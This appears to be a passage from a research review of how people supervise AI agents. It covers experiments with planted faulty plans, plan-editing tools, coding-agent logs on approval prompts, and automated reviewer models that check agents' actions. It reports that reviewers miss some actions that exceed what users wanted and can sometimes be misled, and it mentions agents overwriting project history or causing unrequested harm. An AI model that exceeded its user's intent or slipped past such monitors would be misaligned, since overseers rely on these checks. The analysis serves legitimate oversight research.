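The measure has its own weakness, because the question was about the outcome but the formula uses the quality of the written plan. The credit card plan was rated 3, so trusting it counted as a mistake, although the agent alone got the right result 78% of the time. The Japan plan was rated 5, so trusting it counted as correct, although the agent alone succeeded only 6% of the time. Calibrated trust in the execution avoids this problem, but it didn't improve with involvement either, averaging between 0.64 and 0.66 in every group. It tended to be slightly lower among people with more experience of automatic assistants, so familiarity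 with such tools didn't help people avoid trusting wrong results.

All three faulty plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered relatively risky, and all three good plans were for low-risk tasks. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would examine a plan for a risky task more carefully than a plan of the same quality for a low-risk one.

### More work and less confidence

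People reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration on the NASA-TLX questionnaire when they were involved in planning. Involvement in execution affected how much effort they reported and how well they thought they had done. People were also less confident about the stage they took part in. Calibrated trust stayed the same, so they seem to have become less sure in general without getting better at recognising errors. Some loss of confidence would have been useful if it had applied mainly to the faulty plans.

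The researchers expected the study to take 30 minutes and paid people involved at both stages for ten minutes more. If ten minutes is a fair estimate of the extra time, an improvement of two percentage points over six tasks means one more correct task for about every 80 minutes of extra work. The improvement may also be due to chance. People could do simple tasks, such as setting an alarm, themselves in less time than it takes to supervise the agent.

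He and colleagues conclude that how much users are involved should depend on the task. They propose that the agent first simulate the whole task, so the user can look at the plan and its result together before deciding whether to change anything. They didn't test this, and it would work only for tasks that software can simulate accurately.

### Clarifying questions for spreadsheet users

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* reports a Microsoft experiment in which 24 people used two versions of a spreadsheet agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Act Mode, the agent started work immediately. In Plan Mode, it could ask questions first, then presented a plan of no more than seven short steps and waited for the user to tell it to start. Each person did one task in each mode. Some made a personal budget and a schedule, while others used large datasets to choose a film and plan a holiday.

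The users directly answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. They could skip any that didn't interest them, and the agent was instructed not to ask those again. Instead, it made an assumption and included it in the plan, where the user could see it. This burdens users less than requiring an answer to every question, but it relies on them to notice a wrong assumption later. The table gives averages per task, except for the shares in the second and last rows.

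| | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| New requirements the user mentioned | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Share of all requirements that came after the agent had edited the workbook | 14% | 41% |
| Conversation turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Time taken | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Users very satisfied with the spreadsheet | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

The questions mainly led people to give the same requirements earlier. They also led people to give more detail, with an average of 2.0 follow-up remarks per task in Plan Mode and 0.7 in Act Mode. The agent produced about a third less text and code in Plan Mode, presumably because it had less to redo. But the finished workbooks contained similar information. Budgets made in Act Mode had a median of 10.5 tables, compared with 4.5 in Plan Mode, but only slightly more kinds of content.

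Although the workbooks were similar, people preferred Plan Mode on almost every question about creativity and working with the agent. Fourteen of the 24 praised the ability to edit or rearrange the steps, but only two of them edited a plan this way. Only ten people changed the first plan, either by editing it or by sending a message. Showing plans had been one of the best ways to learn what simulated users wanted, but most people in this study accepted the plan as it was. The Microsoft team describes the benefit as "control without action", meaning that people value being able to intervene even if they never do.

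A preference can reflect a real benefit even when the result is no better. Many people may prefer answering a few questions at the start to repairing a finished spreadsheet, even if it takes a minute and a half longer. The study may also have missed improvements in the workbooks, because the team counted tables, charts and types of content but didn't check whether a budget was accurate or whether its owner still used it a month later.

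People may have felt in control without exercising much control. The team suspects that the agent's assumptions shaped many of the results, since people answered the questions it chose and accepted the plan it wrote. In the 248-person experiment, people trusted faulty plans about as readily as good ones. A feeling of control could make this worse if it leads people to check less. The Microsoft study didn't include planted errors, so it can't show whether feeling in control had this effect.

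The way the study was run may also partly explain the preference for Plan Mode. The tutorial for Plan Mode demonstrated its special features, while Act Mode had no equivalent features to show. A researcher was present throughout and asked people to explain their questionnaire answers, so some may have been polite about the newer tool. People clearly favoured Plan Mode when they compared the tools directly, but rated the two spreadsheets they had made almost identically.

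The preference also varied by task and person. It was strong among people making a budget or schedule but weaker among those searching a dataset. Nine people who mentioned many requirements at the start of both tasks enjoyed Act Mode more, presumably because they had already supplied much of what the agent would have asked for. One person said that if an AI required so much planning, "I might as well just do that myself."

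### Better editing tools without better plans

The 248-person experiment offered only manual editing, so better tools might have led to better plans. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, tested this with AMBIPOM, a system that displays a plan as a diagram. Each box is a task for a specialised agent, such as a web search or a calculation, and the lines show which results each task needs. The user can change the plan in three ways:

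- Feedback on the whole plan is a written comment, after which the language model writes a new version of the entire plan.
- Feedback on part of the plan applies only to the boxes that the user selects. The model rewrites those and leaves the rest alone.
- Direct editing means that the user changes the boxes and lines by hand. The user can also merge several boxes or split one, either manually or by having the model work out the details.

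Thirteen people from one industrial research lab each corrected the plans for eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born. They used a basic version with only whole-plan feedback and basic editing for four questions, and a full version with all the tools for the other four. They reached the right answer in 71% of tasks with the basic version and 63% with the full one. With 52 tasks per version, the difference is only four tasks and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the additional tools helped. People took just over eight minutes per task with either version, although they averaged 45 operations with the full version and 30 with the basic one. They found editing less demanding with the full version, rating the mental effort at 3.9 out of 7 instead of 4.4.

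He, Kim and colleagues argue that the new tools made it easier to produce changes but not to check them. To get a good result from feedback on part of a plan, a user has to select the right boxes, describe the problem, and then make sure the new part still fits the rest.

The model also had trouble with partial rewrites. To keep it focused and protect the rest of the plan, AMBIPOM showed it only the selected boxes and their connections to the others. In a test on arithmetic problems that used ready-made feedback instead of people, feedback on the whole plan led to the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 55% for feedback on a part. The gap was especially large when the plan lacked a step (86% against 13%). Letting the model see the whole plan while it rewrote a part raised the average from 55% to 66%, so the restriction had removed information the model needed.

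One person compared giving feedback on the whole plan to "rolling a dice" and worried that the model might ruin parts that already worked. Editing by hand was predictable but laborious, so people mixed the methods, often using a comment for a large change and then fixing details themselves. Asked for their favourite method, five people chose merging or splitting with the model's help, four chose feedback on the whole plan, four chose feedback on a part, and nobody chose manual editing.

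They may have overestimated the risk that rewriting the whole plan would change other steps. In the tests without people, whole-plan rewrites left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average. But those tests used precise instructions that named the step to change, and a vague comment from a user might lead to more unwanted changes. One unwanted change can also ruin a plan, so the plan still needs checking.

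The study also provides some direct evidence of fatigue. In sessions lasting 70 to 171 minutes, people often recalculated numbers and inspected the results of individual steps early on, but later tended to accept results that looked plausible. The worked example of a tiring user assumes this kind of decline, but the researchers did not measure how fast accuracy fell.

Trust reportedly rose during the sessions, from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7, but this comparison is weak because the first figure measures people's trust in the accuracy of language models in general, and the second measures their trust in the tools for merging and splitting steps. People could easily have held both views from the start.

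### Alternating between planning and execution

Participants in the 248-person experiment couldn't change the plan after execution began. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) tried a more flexible arrangement in *Cocoa*, for scientists who want help with reading and planning research. The scientist highlights a question in a project document, and the agent proposes several plans. After choosing one, the scientist can edit the steps and use a switch to assign each one to the agent or to themselves. For example, the agent could search for papers on a topic, and the scientist could then pick the most important ones before the agent looks for related work.

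The agent stops at each step assigned to the scientist. It can also pause after every step to let the scientist correct the results, for instance by removing irrelevant papers. The scientist can then change the remaining steps or rerun an earlier one. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, the agent replaces them. This arrangement avoids the problem in task 1, because a person who discovers a missing step can still add it.

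Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers used Cocoa to work on an unfinished question from one of their own projects, and used the same agent in an ordinary chat window for a second question. The median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than chat. The median for usefulness was 3.5 with both. Cocoa scored 4 for ease of use and chat 4.5, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. With 16 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

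People using Cocoa spent 34% of the session reading the agent's output, compared with 54% in chat, and 15% correcting or adding to it, compared with 3%. Feng, Pu and colleagues interpret this as a move from passive reading to active steering. The study included no workload questionnaire, and correcting a list can take more effort than reading it, so this shift doesn't show that the work became easier. People edited about a third of the steps and accepted the rest unchanged. The chat window had no editable plan, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit came from having a plan, assigning steps or being able to revise the plan during execution.

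In these sessions, people assigned most steps to the agent, even steps they said they would normally do themselves. Some were curious about what it could do, and others felt short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more of the work for themselves, such as reading papers closely, running experiments and developing arguments. One participant often kept the last step, which concerned what was new about the idea, because they didn't trust the agent with it.

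This change suggests that a short session can mislead researchers about how people want to divide the work. The week-long trial has its own bias, because all seven participants had volunteered to continue, and people who disliked Cocoa had little reason to volunteer.

### Measuring results and burden together

None of these studies measured how much other work people leave undone while they attend to an agent. *Sidekick* (2026) describes an experiment designed to measure this. People do a spreadsheet task and an arithmetic task over eight sessions of eight minutes. They work without an agent in the first and last sessions and with one in the other six, which cover three ways for the agent to communicate with them. The researchers record the total score, the errors, the number of switches between tasks and how long people monitor the agent each time. People complete the NASA-TLX after each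 session. The total score is useful because an agent that does its own task well can still lower the total if it distracts the person too much. The sessions without an agent help separate its effects from those of practice and tiredness.

Even when an experiment records both kinds of measure, the order of the conditions can bias the comparison. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) had people use robots to clear up rubbish and rate their workload after each trial. Everyone first controlled the robots directly, then helped only when needed, and finally let the robots work automatically. By the second trial, people had more practice but had also been working for about an hour, and either could explain a difference in workload. The Microsoft team and Feng, Pu and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the order.

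Excluding participants from the analysis can also hide the burden. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) reports on 131 people who planned with software. The researchers kept only those who finished the study, tried at least two rounds of planning and used the software's explanations, so the difficulty ratings leave out anyone who gave up because planning was too much trouble. *MUSE* (2026), on data-analysis agents, counts how often people restart a task, which reflects wasted effort that a final success rate doesn't show.

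### What short sessions and small samples leave unknown

Each controlled comparison lasted a few hours at most, and most participants had never used the system before. With practice, people might learn which steps usually go wrong and check those first. They might also stop checking altogether, as people often do with automation that seldom fails. Both could happen at different times, and an experiment with six plans per person can't show which effect is stronger after a hundred plans.

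Assigned tasks let researchers check whether a plan is right, but they leave out much of what a real user contributes. The people who set alarms in the 248-person experiment didn't need to get up at 7:30, and they earned only five pence for a correct result. They also had no private preferences that the agent needed to know, although human input should be most useful when it supplies such preferences. The Microsoft team and Feng, Pu and colleagues let people plan for themselves, but then had no independent standard for judging the results. An experiment could combine the two approaches by planting errors in plans that people want for their own use.

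The samples in these experiments are small, so the comparisons can miss real differences. If the true success rates with the two versions of AMBIPOM were 71% and 63%, researchers would need roughly 600 tasks with each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and they had 52. Even the 248-person experiment had about 60 people per group, too few to show reliably who improves plans and who damages them. An agent would need this information to decide whose edits to question.

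The experiments with the clearest measures of success used older models. When He, Kim and colleagues had different models write 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 67 that were faulty or unusable, while GPT-5-mini produced five. People therefore have less to repair in a newer model's plans, unless they give it harder tasks. Records of how often people reject plans in daily use can cover newer models and far more sessions, but they don't usually show whether the rejected plan would have worked.

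## Records of coding agents in everyday use

Companies that run coding agents have records of how people supervise them on real projects, outside experiments. Anthropic has published several analyses of Claude Code, its programming agent, which can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent shows an approval prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the internet. Users can turn the prompts off for some commands or for all of them, so the records also show how much control people choose to keep.

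### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which removes the approval prompts, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user, with a median length of about 45 seconds.

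Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The interruptions suggest that at least some experienced users are still watching, but can't show how many mistakes they miss.

Experience may not be the cause, either. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it within five months of that date, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. These heavy users may have preferred to work this way from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Manual approval was also the default, so new users' low rate of auto-approval partly reflects a setting they hadn't yet changed.

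People also seem less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own agents, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper limits, because the language model that produced them sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

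### How often the agent asks

Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask the user something "more than twice as often as on minimal-complexity tasks". Some summaries have misreported this as a comparison between the agent and its users. AI Agent Economy's blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode*, for example, says the agent stops to ask twice as often as people interrupt it. Anthropic did find that the agent asked more often than people interrupted, but the "more than twice" figure compares complex tasks with simple ones.

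An agent that asks more questions as tasks get harder seems to detect its own uncertainty to some degree. But it may still ask needless questions or fail to ask important ones, as models from the same period often did in HiL-Bench. Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stops and interruptions, and the table lists the most common ones.

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops | Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
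|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
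| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of the agent's stops were for things only the user could provide, such as a password or a choice between approaches. About a third of users' interruptions supplied context or corrections, and the agent might have avoided some of these by asking earlier. But at least 14% came from people who had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, so an interruption doesn't always mean the agent went wrong.

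Independent data show fewer questions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public software projects. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than the agent asked for clarification (about 3%). The developers all chose to install a tool that publishes their sessions, and they may give clearer instructions than most users. *AgentLogs* (2026), which describes a larger collection of logs, warns that this way of recruiting favours successful sessions. Differences in how the two teams defined a question could also explain part of the gap.

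Most objections in these sessions came after the agent had finished its turn. After about 46% of prompts, users let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. An analysis that counts only interruptions would miss about nine tenths of all objections.

### Why people approve commands but reject plans

Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gave an approval rate of 93%. The two approval rates may cover different users and commands, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful.

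Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve without reading, but careful review could produce the same rate. If 30 of 1,000 commands are bad, a user who reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30 approves 97% of commands. A user who refuses 30 commands at random also approves 97%, but lets about 29 of the bad ones through.

The rate also leaves out commands that never produce a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that allows some commands automatically. Many of these rules allow every Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The approval figures therefore underrepresent the people who least want to review commands.

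The gap between plans and commands may exist because people read plans more closely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer the most information, while most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which uses this example, found that weak human review contributed to the problems in 105 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 80 cases, users had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the prompts gave them too little information.

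*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, provides some support for this explanation. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, less often approved four kinds of sensitive action without close review. But developers who were careful with code in general weren't significantly more careful with commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others.

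Plans may also be wrong more often because they contain more decisions. If a single command is acceptable 97% of the time, a plan with 16 independent decisions of the same quality would be acceptable only 61% of the time. People would then reject 39% of plans even if they read plans and commands equally carefully.

People may also reject a plan because it shows them that they want something else. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions with other coding tools, in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went. Only 5% of the interruptions in Anthropic's earlier analysis were to change the requirements, which suggests that changed requirements explain only part of the 39%. But changing a plan is easier than changing work already under way, so people may make such changes when they review the plan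 instead.

Some rejections may be requests for a revision. In Microsoft's spreadsheet experiment, a similar share of people changed the agent's first plan, and nearly all of them liked the result. The 39% rejection rate shows that people often use a plan to redirect the agent, but not that they catch most of its errors. In the 248-person experiment, people trusted most of the faulty plans.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

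Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured, and they worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

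Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Vigilance research would predict a decline, but fatigue explains only a small part of the low refusal rate, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Late in a session, testers refused it only slightly more often than everyday users refuse ordinary commands (about 3% of the time).

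Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. If the command's timing wasn't random, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster. The study therefore supports the idea that attention falls over a session, but doesn't measure how quickly it falls for any one person.

The testers also had little to lose. People protecting their own files might read more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low an estimate for them. But the testers knew it was an evaluation, which could have made them more careful than usual. The command was also clearly dangerous, and a subtle one would be harder to spot. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers with no product to promote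 repeated the test on people's own projects.

Even if the true refusal rate is several times higher, people may have to answer many prompts to stop one mistake. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and people refuse 13.6% of those, they would have to answer about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous command they stop. At five seconds a prompt, that would take about ten hours. If they refused half, they would still have to answer 2,000 prompts, which would take nearly three hours.

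Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of developers who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

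### Automated review in place of prompts

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to. The agent can read files and edit those in the project without review. Most other actions, such as running commands, go to the reviewing model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to approve something harmful. It makes a quick decision first and reasons at length only if that decision is to block. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

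In March, Anthropic reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model flagged the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, someone who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Automated review avoids the problem of fatigue but still relies on guesses about what the user wants, so Anthropic advises against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

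Other companies report that automated review greatly reduces interruptions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox that limits the files and network connections it can use, and it must request approval to go beyond those limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. In manual mode, 720 of them would have interrupted the user. An automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

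If the reviewer was right about the 713 actions, 99% of the prompts would have interrupted people unnecessarily. That helps explain why people stop reading the prompts. It may also explain why a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users, like many Claude Code users, had allowed every command that begins with "python". *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that at Cursor, which makes another coding agent, an automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

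The companies published these figures themselves to explain a new feature, and the figures measure interruptions better than missed dangers. OpenAI's tests also found that someone could, in some cases, mislead the reviewer into approving a command. Even so, the companies are moving away from asking people about every action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the starting mode in recent versions of Claude Code for the command line and VS Code.

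### Who plans and who executes

Approval prompts mostly concern details that users leave to the agent anyway. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. This could be another reason people reject far more plans than commands.

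Developers showed a similar preference in the survey by Wu and colleagues. Only 34% gave their agent high autonomy in planning, the lowest share among 11 activities, compared with 53% for testing. But the kind of activity accounted for only 2% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers accounted for 28%. An agent that decides when to ask for input based only on the type of task would therefore suit many users badly.

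Expert users gave the agent more work at a time. In Anthropic's analysis, each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices had firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, and users with at least intermediate expertise had it in 28% to 33%. "Expertise" here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who knows exactly what a program has to calculate can count as an expert without knowing how to code.

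This suggests that a few instructions from someone who knows the subject can help more than constant supervision by someone who doesn't. But language models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice.

The share of decisions attributed to users may also overstate their influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts study data with a coding agent. For each of four decisions about the analysis, the agent favoured one of two reasonable options, picked by coin flip. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Users recorded as making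 most of the planning decisions may therefore still be following the agent's suggestions.

### What logs can't show

Users choose their own settings, so comparing settings also means comparing different people and tasks. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The automated check might explain the difference, but people may also use manual approval for riskier work, or the safety system may flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode.

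Logs also record what people clicked but not why. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so an agent shouldn't treat it as permission to make the same decision alone in future. It is just as unclear why users accept finished work. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote almost everything, and 56% when they shared the writing. But the code from sessions where the agent wrote almost everything introduced about three times as many security flaws per line, so the higher acceptance rate may mean people checked less.

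Logs don't record what the agent would have planned if it hadn't asked the user a question. Suppose an agent asks 100 questions and then completes every task. If it would have guessed 80 of the answers correctly, only 20 of the questions changed the plan, but the log looks the same as if all 100 had been necessary. When the agent doesn't ask, the log doesn't contain the answer the user would have given, so a poor assumption may go unnoticed as long as the program runs.

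Giving outside researchers access to the data makes it easier to check a company's counts, but it doesn't supply the missing comparison. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, for example, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

Before asking the user a question, a coding agent could record its best guess at the answer, and researchers could count how often the user's reply differed. To find out whether the replies improved the result, researchers could have the agent act on its guess in a random share of low-stakes cases, with the user's consent, and compare the outcomes.
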